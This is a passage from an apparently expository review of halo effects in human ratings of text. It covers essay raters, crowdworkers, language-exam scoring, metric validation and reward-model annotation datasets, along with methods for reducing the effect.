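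Sai and colleagues also wrote 34 templates that could be used in a more direct experiment. Each template damages one quality of a text, for example by reordering a summary's sentences to make it less coherent, or by adding spelling mistakes to make it less fluent. They used the damaged texts to test automatic metrics, and asked 15 computer science graduates only how serious each kind of damage was. Crowdworkers could score the original and damaged texts on every criterion, with one group rating the criteria together and the other rating them separately. Comparing the groups would show how much of any halo effect comes from joint rating.

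## Do trained essay raters show the same effect?

Trained essay raters show a halo effect too, and there is no sign that theirs is smaller than crowdworkers'. The best evidence comes from Lai and colleagues, who had six groups of 40 trained raters score the same 2,000 school essays. The average correlation between scores for different criteria was .67 when the same people scored every criterion and .54 when different people scored each one. But correcting for random rating errors raises the .54 to about .80, so the criteria would be closely related even without this halo effect.

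### Six groups of raters

Seventh-grade pupils wrote the essays in response to a single expository prompt. The raters worked at two Pearson scoring centres. The four criteria were development of ideas, organisation, voice and conventions, each scored from 0 to 3. Four of the groups scored one criterion each, the fifth scored all four, and the sixth gave each essay a single overall score.

Unlike Ito and Kashima's crowdworkers, the raters in the four single-criterion groups never scored a second criterion.

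Every group trained on the same example essays. Two randomly chosen raters from each group scored each essay, so each person scored about 100 essays on average, and Lai and colleagues added the two raters' scores together. Despite this shared training, two raters gave an essay exactly the same score on a criterion only 54% to 61% of the time.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Lai and colleagues arranged their correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that shows how several qualities (traits) correlate when researchers measure each in several ways (methods). Campbell and Fiske introduced the matrix in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) because every score depends partly on the quality being measured and partly on the procedure. They named Thorndike's halo effect as the first known example of a procedure distorting scores,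 and wrote that researchers need several traits and several methods to demonstrate such a distortion clearly.

In one of their examples, which uses data on schoolchildren from 1934, measures correlated far more strongly when they shared a method than when they shared a trait. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

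In the essay study, the traits are the four criteria, and the methods are separate rating (a different group for each criterion) and joint rating (one group for all four):

| | Dev., separate | Org., separate | Voice, separate | Conv., separate | Dev., joint | Org., joint | Voice, joint | Conv., joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, separate | (.50) | | | | | | | |
| Organisation, separate | .56 | (.50) | | | | | | |
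| Voice, separate | .59 | .63 | (.47) | | | | | |
| Conventions, separate | .42 | .52 | .50 | (.55) | | | | |
| Development, joint | **.61** | .55 | .57 | .48 | (.43) | | | |
| Organisation, joint | .51 | **.65** | .58 | .53 | .73 | (.48) | | |
| Voice, joint | .51 | .56 | **.61** | .51 | .71 | .75 | (.39) | |
| Conventions, joint | .39 | .51 | .49 | **.67** | .55 | .65 | .62 | (.49) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The bold figures compare separate and joint scores for the same criterion, and should be high because both procedures are supposed to measure the same thing.

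Campbell and Fiske also expected each bold figure to be higher than the correlations between different criteria. This holds when joint scores are compared with separate scores, but not within the joint group. The joint raters' scores for organisation correlated most strongly with their own scores for voice (.75), and at only .65 with the other group's scores for organisation.

The six correlations between different criteria within each procedure show the halo effect most directly. All six were .12 to .17 higher in joint rating than in separate rating. Lai and colleagues describe this as inflation of up to 16–24%, which is the difference divided by the joint-rating correlation. Dividing by the separate-rating correlation instead gives an increase of 19–31%.

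The order of the correlations hardly changed between the two procedures. Organisation and voice were the most closely related criteria under both, and development and conventions were the least. Raters who scored the criteria together could evidently still tell that some had more in common than others.

The separate raters agreed with each other better than the joint raters did on all four criteria, so carelessness in separate rating doesn't explain this result, though it could still explain Ito and Kashima's.

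### Correcting for unreliability

Random errors make all these correlations too low. The usual correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. The reliabilities must be for the same kind of score as the correlation, but the bracketed figures in the matrix are reliabilities for one rater, while the other figures are correlations between sums over two raters. The sum is more reliable than a single rater's score. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the sum is 2r/(1 + r), so .50 becomes .67.

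The bold figures confirm that the correlations were computed from scores summed across raters. With single raters whose errors were independent, separate and joint scores for development could correlate at no more than √(.50 × .43), or .46, but the observed correlation was .61. With summed scores, the limit is .63. After correction for unreliability, the four bold figures become .96, .99, 1.02 and .98, so the two procedures measured practically the same thing on each criterion.

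The corrected figures below don't appear in Lai and colleagues' report, but follow from its published correlations:

| Criteria | Separate, published | Separate, corrected | Joint, published | Joint, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | .56 | .84 | .73 | 1.17 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .90 | .71 | 1.22 |
| Organisation and voice | .63 | .96 | .75 | 1.24 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .61 | .55 | .87 |
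| Organisation and conventions | .52 | .76 | .65 | 1.00 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .74 | .62 | 1.02 |
| Average | .54 | .80 | .67 | 1.09 |

Four of the joint correlations exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Noisy scores can produce such values by chance. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated data with a true correlation of .80 and got corrected values from .38 to 1.72, about 10% of them above 1. But chance has much less effect with 2,000 essays. The standard error of the 1.17 correlation is only about .03, treating the essays as independent and ignoring differences between raters.

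Shared errors are a better explanation, because in joint rating the same people gave both scores. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) explain in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* that a larger sample doesn't remove the distortion these errors cause.

Joint scores on one criterion can also be correlated with separate scores on another, such as organisation with voice. No rater contributed to both scores. After correction, these 12 correlations average .80, the same as in separate rating. So joint rating seems to have made an individual rater's scores more alike without adding an error that all the raters shared.

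Adding two raters' scores together hides part of the effect. Assuming a true correlation of .84 between development and organisation, the published figures imply that the two scores correlated at about .68 when they came from the same joint rater and about .38 when they came from two different joint raters. The averages over all six pairs of criteria are about .61 and .36, so having the same rater score both criteria raised the correlation by about .25.

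Some of this may come from differences in general severity, which training reduces but rarely eliminates.

### Criterion factors and method factors

Lai and colleagues also tested for halo with structural equation models, in which a few unobserved factors produce the observed scores. The first model had only a factor for each criterion. The second added a factor for each rating procedure, so that a joint organisation score depended on the essay's organisation, a factor shared by all joint scores, and random error. The second model fitted clearly better, and they concluded that the joint scores contained a halo effect.

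But in the model, the separate scores also shared a common factor, which could not have come from one person scoring several criteria. By the published estimates, this factor accounts for 64% to 72% of the explained variance in those scores and correlates at .91 with the factor for joint rating. Lai and colleagues found this odd and suggested that different raters' scores for the same essay may not be independent.

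A simpler explanation is that both factors mostly represent how good the essay is. If so, the model removes true halo along with illusory halo, so its estimates of the remaining correlations between criteria (−.11 to .66) are too low. The −.11 for development and conventions is hard to believe, because completely separate raters produced a correlation of .42.

Another reason for caution is that this type of model often fails to produce a solution, or produces impossible values such as negative variances, even with simulated data built to suit it (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*). Experts still disagree about which alternative to use.

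Lai and colleagues also inferred from the model that organisation contributed most to the halo effect and conventions least. The raters had learned to score development first, then organisation, voice and conventions, so the difference might come from the order of scoring, but nobody recorded the order they used. The difference may also not exist, because the estimated rise in the correlation for a single rater was between .23 and .30 for every pair of criteria. An even rise fits a general impression, or general severity, better than one salient criterion.

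### Two distinguishable qualities at best

Lai and colleagues then used only the separate and overall scores to examine how many different qualities the criteria measured. They concluded that raters could distinguish two at best, conventions and everything else, and even those two correlated at .85. In a model with a factor for each criterion, organisation and voice correlated at .99, close to the .96 in the table above. The journal article, *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, reaches the same conclusion.

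The tests of fit were less decisive. Two favoured the four-factor model, while a third, which penalises complex models more heavily, gave similar results for the one-factor and two-factor models. The case for two factors rests mainly on the high correlations. Development and conventions correlated at only .62 in the four-factor model, so a pupil could have good ideas and poor spelling.

Having one rater score organisation and another score voice lowered the correlation between the two scores, but they still didn't give separate information about a pupil. This may matter more than the halo effect itself to anyone who designs a scoring form.

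The corrected correlations may still be too high, because they include any halo effect the separate raters shared. A rater who scores only organisation still sees the spelling mistakes, and Trüb and colleagues found signs that spelling influences the scores for other qualities.

### Differences between the groups

Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random. The raters who scored only development or only organisation worked at a centre in the midwestern United States, and all the others worked in the southwest. The groups also differed in age. Only 40% of the joint raters were under 60, compared with 85% of those who scored only development.

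Location probably doesn't explain the result, because the separate raters of voice and conventions worked at the same centre as the joint raters, and the correlation between those two criteria still rose from .50 to .62, much like the others. Age is harder to rule out, though the groups had similar rates of agreement and there is no obvious reason why older raters would show more halo.

The low reliabilities are a bigger problem for the exact figures, because when reliabilities are near .50, a small change in one noticeably changes the corrected correlation. For example, if the true reliability of the separate development scores were .45 instead of .50, their correlation with organisation would be .87 instead of .84. But that change wouldn't bring the joint correlations below 1. The study also used only one prompt and one age group, so the amount of true halo could differ considerably for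 other texts.

### Two raters and a Dutch speaking exam

Testing companies can look for a halo effect without hiring a separate group of raters for each criterion, as long as two people rate each candidate. Bechger, Maris and Hsiao applied this approach to a state examination in Dutch as a second language in *Assessing the Size of Halo-effects in Performance-Based Tests* (2007). The journal article *Detecting halo effects in performance-based examinations* (2010) presents the same approach.

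Candidates in the speaking exam responded aloud to a series of practical situations. Two raters independently judged all of a candidate's recordings on aspects such as tempo, content and vocabulary. The halo effect here runs between assignments rather than between criteria, but the statistical problem is the same.

Bechger and colleagues randomly divided the assignments into two halves. If raters judge each assignment independently, a candidate's scores on the two halves should correlate equally whether they come from one rater or from two. In the July 2006 exam, the correlation was .855 when the same rater scored both halves and .715 when different raters did.

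They expressed the gap as a change in the length of the exam. First they used the formula for adding two scores to estimate the reliability of the whole exam, which was .92 from the correlation within raters (R₁) and .83 from the correlation between raters (R₂). They then calculated

k = R₁(1 − R₂) / [R₂(1 − R₁)]

The exam would have to be 2.36 times as long to be as reliable as one rater's scores made it look. The halo effect makes the scores less informative, but it raises any estimate of reliability based on how closely one rater's scores agree with each other.

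In a small pilot, Bechger and colleagues had the recordings of 50 candidates rated again, this time by randomly chosen raters for each combination of candidate and assignment. The two correlations were now nearly equal (.807 and .813), and k was 0.96. With so few candidates, k is imprecise. Its standard deviation was about 0.4 when the researchers repeatedly swapped the first and second raters at random.

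The method can't distinguish a rater's impression of a particular candidate from a general tendency to score harshly. The pilot doesn't resolve this, because mixing the raters breaks up both kinds of error.

### What training changes

No experiment seems to have given the same texts to crowdworkers and trained raters under both procedures, so we can't say how much training reduces the halo effect. The average correlation rose by about .10 among Ito and Kashima's crowdworkers, and by about .25 for a single rater among Lai and colleagues' trained raters. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the .25 may include general severity and its baseline uses different people for each criterion, while the crowdworkers could carry impressions between tasks. But they give no reason to think that trained raters are immune.

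Some studies of trained raters seem more reassuring, but their methods can miss a halo effect that all the raters share. *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment* examined five experienced raters of the English exam IELTS and found signs of halo in only one. It also cites a 1994 study by George Engelhard that found halo in two of 15 raters. Eckes and Jin flagged three of 12 specialists. These methods identify raters whose scores depart from a pattern estimated from the whole group, so if every rater has a moderate halo effect, it becomes part of that pattern and goes undetected.

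Training should help most with inadequate discrimination between criteria, because it gives raters a shared definition of each criterion and examples of each score. It is less clear why training would stop a rater's overall liking for an essay from affecting the score on each criterion. In Singer and LeMahieu's study, experienced teachers still gave different scores depending on whether they scored the whole essay or its parts first.

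Training can also reduce halo without making the scores more accurate. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) had people rate videotaped performances in two jobs. Training reduced halo, more for one job than for the other, but did not improve accuracy. People who learn that similar scores are a mistake may simply spread their scores out. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, which combined ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only .05 between measures of accuracy and of rating errors such as halo.

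The content of the training seems to matter. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined the research on frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a common standard for judging performance, and found that it improves accuracy. Lai and colleagues' raters had similar training, in which they studied example essays with explanations of the scores, but their joint scores still shared enough error to push the corrected correlations above 1.

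## When does the contamination change the conclusions drawn from ratings?

Whether halo effects change the conclusions depends on what the ratings are used for and whether workers share the same halo, since averaging across workers removes only impressions particular to individual workers. A shared halo distorts conclusions most when the ratings are used to identify which quality of a text is weak or to test whether a program measures one particular quality. It often matters less for ranking texts by overall quality, although some kinds of halo change the ranking too.

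### Averaging over workers

In the worked example, each score was the sum of true quality, the worker's impression and an independent error, with variances of 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The true correlation between the criteria was .50. If each worker's impression is private, averaging over n workers divides the variance of impressions and errors by n, and the averages for two criteria correlate as follows:

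- joint rating: (0.5 + 0.6/n) / (1 + 0.8/n)
- separate rating: 0.5 / (1 + 0.8/n)

If half of the impression variance is common to all workers and arises under both procedures, averaging doesn't shrink that half. The formulas then become (0.8 + 0.3/n) / (1.3 + 0.5/n) for joint rating and 0.8 / (1.3 + 0.5/n) for separate rating.

| Workers per text | Private impressions, joint | Private impressions, separate | Half shared, joint | Half shared, separate |
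|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .61 | .28 | .61 | .44 |
| 3 | .55 | .39 | .61 | .55 |
| 10 | .52 | .46 | .61 | .59 |
| 100 | .50 | .50 | .62 | .61 |

If workers' impressions are private, both procedures approach the true correlation as workers are added, and with ten workers the choice between them hardly matters. If the impressions are partly shared (the common rater halo effect), both approach .62 instead. Hiring more workers then makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias, and neither does separate rating.

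The scoring form may cause a halo effect that all raters share. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied a large testing programme for narrative writing and found that the usual grid layout of the scoring guide led raters to give scores that researchers would normally attribute to a halo effect. Adding raters wouldn't correct this, because they would all use the same guide.

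Nobody seems to have measured how much of crowdworkers' halo is specific to each rater rather than shared. In two samples of supervisors' ratings of employees, Jackson and co-authors found that rater effects explained more than 49% of the variance, and general effects more than 27%. At those percentages, the rater effects would be almost twice as large as the general effects with one rater, but less than a fifth as large when ten raters' scores are averaged. The rater effects probably include overall severity as well as halo.

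The essay scores in Lai and colleagues' study also suggest that joint rating adds mostly error specific to each rater, since the extra correlation didn't appear between scores from different people. Averaging across raters would therefore remove most of the difference between joint and separate rating in that study, but not any halo common to both procedures. Agreement between raters can't rule out that common halo. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites a study of ten nursing homes where independent raters agreed significantly with each other, although their scores still showed halo.

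### Ranking by overall quality

Suppose two systems write restaurant reviews. System A has good style and poor organisation, system B is middling at both, and their true averages are equal. The table shows what happens under three kinds of halo that all workers share.

| | A: style | A: organisation | A: average | B: style | B: organisation | B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
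| Both scores move halfway to their average | 3.95 | 3.05 | 3.5 | 3.45 | 3.55 | 3.5 |
| Organisation moves halfway to style | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.95 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.45 |
| Workers like A's tone and add 0.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

When workers pull a text's style and organisation scores towards their average, the average stays the same, so the ranking of texts by average score doesn't change. When a text's style influences its organisation score, style gets too much weight in the average, and text A, which has the better style, ranks first. A also ranks first, by a similar margin, when workers raise its scores because they like its tone.

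Halo can also make an overall score look more reliable. In Ito and Kashima's restaurant reviews, the estimated average correlation between criteria was .43 when workers rated them separately and .55 when they rated them together. With five criteria, those correlations imply an internal consistency of .79 and .86 for the sum of a worker's scores. But some of that gain may come from the worker's personal impression affecting all five scores, and another worker wouldn't reproduce it.

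Ratings with more halo are sometimes more accurate, which can happen in at least two ways. Psychologists call this the halo-accuracy paradox, a term that goes back to a 1981 article by William Cooper.

A general impression can contain useful information. Suppose the true style and organisation scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at .50, and a worker's judgment of each contains independent error with a variance of 1. The worker's scores then correlate at .25, and their average squared error is 1. If the worker moves both scores halfway to their average, the correlation rises to .74, well above the true value, but the average squared error falls to 0.69. The style judgment helps improve the organisation score because texts with good style tend to be well organised. For a more careful worker with an error variance of 0.1, the same adjustment raises the average squared error from 0.10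 to 0.125.

Careless raters can appear to be free of halo because their random errors lower the correlation between criteria. Those errors also make their scores less accurate, so a comparison of careful and careless raters can show accuracy rising with halo even if halo itself only reduces accuracy.

To study accuracy, researchers need a standard to compare the ratings with. In Borman's *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), 14 experts rated recorded work performances, and their agreement was so high (a median intraclass correlation of .97) that their average ratings could serve as true scores. The study then compared the ratings of 146 students with those averages. Studies of this kind often use four measures of accuracy that Lee Cronbach proposed in 1955. Applied to texts, they are:

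- elevation: whether the rater's scores are too high or too low in general
- differential elevation: whether the rater is right about which texts are better overall
- stereotype accuracy: whether the rater is right about which criteria get higher scores in general
- differential accuracy: whether the rater is right about each text's particular strengths and weaknesses

Ranking requires differential elevation, while diagnosis requires differential accuracy, so the same halo effect can be harmless for one and harmful for the other.

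In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), Murphy and Balzer found an average correlation of .05 between rating errors and accuracy across all four kinds of accuracy. They found no conditions under which the relationship changed, and even after statistical corrections, about nine in ten of the correlations were below .11. They advised against using measures of rater error in place of measures of accuracy.

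This is good advice, but it doesn't show that halo is harmless. The average combines halo with leniency and range restriction (using too little of the scale), and the opposite effects of carelessness and halo could cancel out. Results also depend on the halo index. In the laboratory study *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy rose with one index and fell with another. The relationship between several rater errors and accuracy also depended on how much true halo the performances contained.

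In *Nature and consequences of halo error*, Murphy and colleagues also questioned whether halo always does harm. Michela (2022), by contrast, argues in *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching* that halo undermines the validity of student ratings, particularly when universities use them for overall decisions such as pay. The two views are compatible, because a rater's overall impression can improve a ranking if it is based on the quality of the work, but can make it worse if it is based on something irrelevant, such as a lecturer's charm or a text's confident tone.

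### Finding the weak quality

Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, distinguish between selecting the best model and assessing how good it is. They think current evaluations concentrate on selection, although developers need this second assessment to find serious faults. Separate criteria are mainly useful for that assessment.

A halo effect can mislead a developer, as with the restaurant systems. System A's obvious weakness is its organisation, which scores 2.6. If workers pull its style and organisation scores halfway towards their average, organisation appears as 3.05, and a team that fixes everything below 3 would leave it alone. The gap between the two scores also shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.9. If the random error stays the same, the team would need four times as many ratings to detect that gap equally reliably.

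The damage is greater if style influences the ratings for organisation. Both systems then get 3.5 for organisation, although B is a full point better. If workers moved their organisation ratings two thirds of the way towards style instead of halfway, A would get 3.8 and B about 3.47, so A would wrongly appear to be better organised.

Liking A's tone, by contrast, gives A an undeserved lead in the ranking but leaves the gap between its style and organisation ratings at 1.8 points. A team could still see what to fix first, unless it relied on a fixed cut-off such as a rating of 3.

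How much diagnostic information the contamination can remove also depends on true halo, the real correlation between the qualities. In Lai and colleagues' essays, organisation and voice were almost the same quality even when different people scored them, so a perfect rater would seldom have found one good and the other bad. Machine-written text may be more uneven across qualities. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a reanalysis of summaries from a 2004 competition in which language quality and coverage of the source were almost uncorrelated, although summaries needed good language to achieve high coverage.

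### Testing automatic metrics

Researchers usually test an automatic metric, a program that scores text, by checking how closely its scores correlate with human ratings of overall quality. Sai and colleagues criticise this practice because it reveals little about the specific criteria. Halo between specific criteria does limited harm in such a test, but it is more serious when a metric is supposed to measure one criterion.

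Suppose style and organisation are unrelated and vary equally, and all workers move their organisation ratings halfway towards their style ratings. A program that measures only style would then correlate at .71 with the human ratings for organisation, and so would a program that measures organisation perfectly. These correlations couldn't show which program measures organisation. Adding workers would make both estimates more precise, but they would still be equal.

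Private impressions don't cause this problem, because a program can't predict them from the text. In the earlier worked example, a perfect metric would correlate at .75 with one worker's scores and at .96 with the average of ten.

Some metrics are models trained to predict human ratings. If style has contaminated the organisation scores used for training, the model will predict those scores better by rewarding good style, so the metric's own organisation scores will partly reflect style.

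*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined the SummEval ratings in which three experts scored summaries from 17 models for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The same expert's coherence and relevance scores correlated at .65 to .71 (Kendall's τ), nearly as high as the .69 to .81 between different experts' coherence scores. The two criteria have distinct definitions, so Xiao and colleagues suspected a problem in the rating process and warned that it could affect any metric trained or tested on these ratings.

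In their published results, coherence and relevance correlated at .67 on average when the same expert scored both and at .65 when different experts did, so a halo effect particular to each expert explains almost none of the overlap. This is expected if the correlations compare averages for whole models, as they probably do, because averaging over 100 summaries removes most of an expert's private impressions of individual texts. Either better models really write summaries that are both more coherent and more relevant, or the experts share a halo effect.

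Xiao and colleagues also tested G-Eval, a metric that prompts a language model to score text. With GPT-4, the version for coherence correlated at .65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at .75 with both their fluency and relevance ratings. It also correlated more strongly with the fluency ratings than the version designed for fluency did (.60). With only 17 models, these differences could be due to chance, and the problem could be in G-Eval's scores, the experts' ratings or both. But anyone who had checked only the .65 correlation would have concluded that the metric measures coherence reasonably well.

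Another metric, SummaQA, responded only to consistency. Xiao and colleagues preferred it as a measure of consistency, even though G-Eval's consistency scores correlated slightly better with the experts' scores. This seems the right way to choose a metric for one criterion, since knowing what the score means matters more than a slightly stronger correlation.

### Training language models on several attributes

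Developers also use ratings to train reward models, which predict how people would rate a response. They then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Training a reward model has much the same effect as averaging ratings, because the model receives the text but not the annotator's identity. It can learn a preference that most annotators share, but not one annotator's liking for one response.

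In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), annotators scored more than 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each response had only one annotator. For its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 US contractors scored 21,362 responses on the same attributes, with at least three annotators per response.

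This is joint rating with an overall criterion. The guidelines put helpfulness first and describe it as an "overall quality rating", which could encourage annotators to form a general impression before they score the other attributes. Helpfulness correlated with the other attributes as follows:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 (kappa) |
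|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .85 | .94 | .79 |
| Coherence | .63 | .50 | .43 |
| Complexity | .24 | .18 | .43 |
| Verbosity | .26 | .06 | .55 |

Wang and colleagues think correctness became more closely related to helpfulness because nearly all the newer responses were coherent, which left accuracy as the main difference between them. The definitions also overlap, since correctness includes covering everything the user asked for, and a response that omits half of it is less helpful.

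The scores also show signs of halo. The kappa for helpfulness was also .79. If we treat the kappas as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about .92. Two independent sets of scores for the same quality would then correlate at about .92, slightly below the observed .94, so each annotator's two scores probably share some error. But the data fit either a true correlation close to 1 with a little halo or a lower true correlation with a lot of halo. Without halo, a true correlation of .80 would appear as about .74.

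Annotators didn't give every attribute the same score. In one example from the guidelines, a response that blames eczema on a tainted soul gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence. The low correlations for complexity and verbosity are weaker evidence against a halo effect than they look, because a higher score on those scales doesn't imply a better response. An annotator who likes a response has no obvious reason to call it wordier. Coherence is a better test. After the same correction for unreliability, it correlates with helpfulness at about .62, so it seems to be a distinct attribute.

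The researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations, partly to raise agreement. For each response, they kept the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most, and they dropped the response if those annotators' helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. This should remove unusual impressions, but a halo effect that most annotators share would remain.

The remaining halo may not matter much for choosing the better of two responses. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0%, the best result in June 2024, on RewardBench, which tests that choice. The halo matters more to a developer who wants to reward correctness separately from helpfulness. Helpfulness predicts about 89% of the variance in correctness, and roughly 8 of the remaining 11 percentage points could be random error, so the correctness score adds very little information beyond the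 helpfulness score.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduces a later dataset of preferences between responses, with a sentence or two explaining each choice. It searches these explanations for words linked to the attributes, such as "accurate" for correctness. The search shows which qualities annotators mention, but an annotator who prefers a response for its tone may still justify the choice by calling it accurate.

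Nobody seems to have separated true from illusory halo in these datasets by collecting ratings of one attribute at a time. HelpSteer2's repeated annotations would allow a check without new ratings, by comparing how attributes correlate within and between annotators.

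## How can the effect be prevented or corrected, and at what cost?

The most direct way to stop one score from influencing another is to give each criterion to different workers, but this costs twice as much as joint rating at Ito and Kashima's prices. Other changes to the task are cheaper, but researchers have tested most of them on teachers and trained markers, and hardly at all on crowdworkers. Statistical correction is cheaper still. In a test on crowdworkers' joint ratings, it usually improved estimates of a text's general quality but was unreliable for single criteria.

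### A different worker for each criterion

Ito and Kashima released their separate tasks on different days to keep workers from carrying an impression from one task to the next. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) similarly suggests leaving more time between conditions or using different people for each. Nobody seems to have measured how long a crowdworker's impression of a text lasts, so a day may not be enough.

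A stricter rule is that no worker rates the same text twice. One person could rate ten reviews for style and ten others for organisation. Under this rule, Ito and Kashima would have needed at least 500 workers, each rating all 50 reviews once, to get 100 ratings per text on each of five criteria. Getting five ratings per text on each criterion would take only 25 workers.

To separate the criteria fully, Humphry and Heldsinger had each of 27 trained markers score only one criterion, on a set of 632 school stories, without seeing anyone else's scores. The scores for a story were still suspiciously uniform across the nine criteria, so the researchers ruled out one marker's general impression as the main cause. In a later account, Brightpath's *Our research examining rubrics to assess writing*, Heldsinger reports that the same test showed halo did cause some of the uniformity. Both accounts can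 be right if halo was a minor cause.

Full separation can't remove true halo, or an impression that all the markers share.

### Hiding what a criterion doesn't need

Novikova and colleagues hid the list of facts from workers who rated naturalness. This is a sensible precaution that also saves reading time, but their study can't isolate its effect.

Restaurant reviews have no list to hide, but researchers could correct the spelling in the copies they give to workers who rate organisation. Spelling is a good place to start because Trüb and colleagues found it to be one of the two main triggers of halo. A spell-checker would make most of the corrections. Workers who rate readability should still see the original, because spelling mistakes make a text harder to read. Researchers still need to test this idea on crowdworkers.

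### Random order and the overall question

van der Lee and colleagues recommend random or counterbalanced order for the texts in an evaluation. Full counterbalancing uses every possible order, which means 24 orders for four items and 120 for five, so they consider random order sufficient in most cases. The same reasoning applies to criteria.

Putting the criteria in random order spreads the influence of the first criterion over all the others, but doesn't remove it. Ito and Kashima shuffled the criteria in their joint tasks and still found more uniform scores than in separate tasks. Kim's experiment with novice essay raters gave only weak evidence that random order reduced halo.

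Randomizing the order of the criteria is more useful if workers see one criterion at a time and can't go back. With five criteria, a fifth of the scores then come from workers who haven't yet scored that text on anything else. Researchers could compare those scores with later ones to estimate how much earlier questions affect the scores, without paying for more ratings.

Leaving out the overall question may help if that question encourages workers to form a general impression, but the evidence is thin. In Humphry and Heldsinger's one-criterion test, the uniform patterns remained even without an overall judgment. Singer and LeMahieu advise asking for the overall score first, which protects that score but may not help the others. A project that needs both overall and criterion scores can ask different workers for the overall score. At Ito and Kashima's rate, this adds two cents per rating,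 minus any savings from removing the overall question from the joint task.

A researcher can also calculate an overall score from the scores on specific criteria. Van der Lee and colleagues favour specific criteria over an overall rating, and suggest that regression could show how much each criterion contributes to general quality. However, the regression weights would be misleading if workers rated the criteria together and their overall impression influenced every score.

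### Rewriting the scoring guide

Humphry and Heldsinger got their clearest result by redesigning the scoring guide for a Western Australian writing test that about 87,000 pupils took each year. The original guide had nine criteria, including an overall judgment, and most used the same range of 0 to 7. About 55% of pupils got the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. Their totals clustered around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for all 1s, all 2s and all 3s. The same pupils' reading and mathematics scores did not cluster this way.

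The researchers first removed overlapping wording from the marking guide. For example, the original guide gave credit for two or more events in sequence under one criterion and for two or more connected ideas under another. In a trial with 20 markers and 300 stories, this change only modestly reduced the uniformity of scores across criteria.

They then wrote a new guide by comparing about 100 sample stories and describing the differences they could see. The guide had seven levels for vocabulary but only three for paragraphing. The clusters had appeared in five successive years but were absent in the three years after the change.

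The new guide may not have reduced halo as much as this suggests, because clustering depends on the scales as well as on the markers. Suppose a marker scores three criteria purely by general impression. If each criterion has four levels with the same cut-offs, the total can only be 0, 3, 6 or 9. If the criteria have three, four and five evenly spaced levels, the total can be any whole number from 0 to 9. The clusters disappear, although the marker still relies entirely on general impression.

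*Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing* (Humphry, 2020) found that some halo remained after Australia's national writing tests adopted the new guide. It examined essays that two people had marked. The combination of 6 for audience and 5 for ideas was 1.9 times as common when both scores came from the same marker as when they came from different markers. For a 3 on both, the ratio was only 1.17. Scores for paragraphing seemed to depend partly on scores for audience, but not the reverse.

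Humphry recommends merging criteria that give little separate information. Merging is probably a good idea in crowdsourcing too, since it saves money and gives workers fewer criteria to confuse. It also loses detail, but this matters little if workers couldn't supply that detail anyway. Lai and colleagues' essay raters, for instance, could barely distinguish organisation from voice, even when different people scored each one.

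Better definitions of the criteria are also cheap. In a review cited by Gehrmann and colleagues, 279 of 478 evaluation questions from research on computer-written text did not define the criterion. Like training, clear definitions should help most with inadequate discrimination.

### Warnings, practice and evidence

Warning raters about a specific halo effect can reduce it. Jansen and colleagues (2021) varied the spelling in four essays by learners of English and had 51 trainee teachers assess them. More spelling mistakes led to lower scores on almost every quality. In a second study, teachers who learned about this effect beforehand judged the essays with less bias.

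A crowdsourcing task could include a similar instruction, such as "ignore spelling when you judge organisation", at almost no cost. A researcher could test whether it helps by showing it to a random half of the workers. A vaguer warning against giving similar scores is riskier, because workers may respond only by spreading their scores out, as Borman's trainees seem to have done.

Practice texts may help too. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest starting with examples of very good and very bad output so that people can calibrate their scores. Mixed examples, such as a well-organised review full of spelling mistakes, would probably work better against halo effects, because examples that are good or bad in every respect could teach workers that the qualities always go together.

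Mixed examples can also serve as hidden checks. Van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence, however, that excluding everyone who fails such checks can leave an unrepresentative sample, and that the checks themselves can encourage careless answers.

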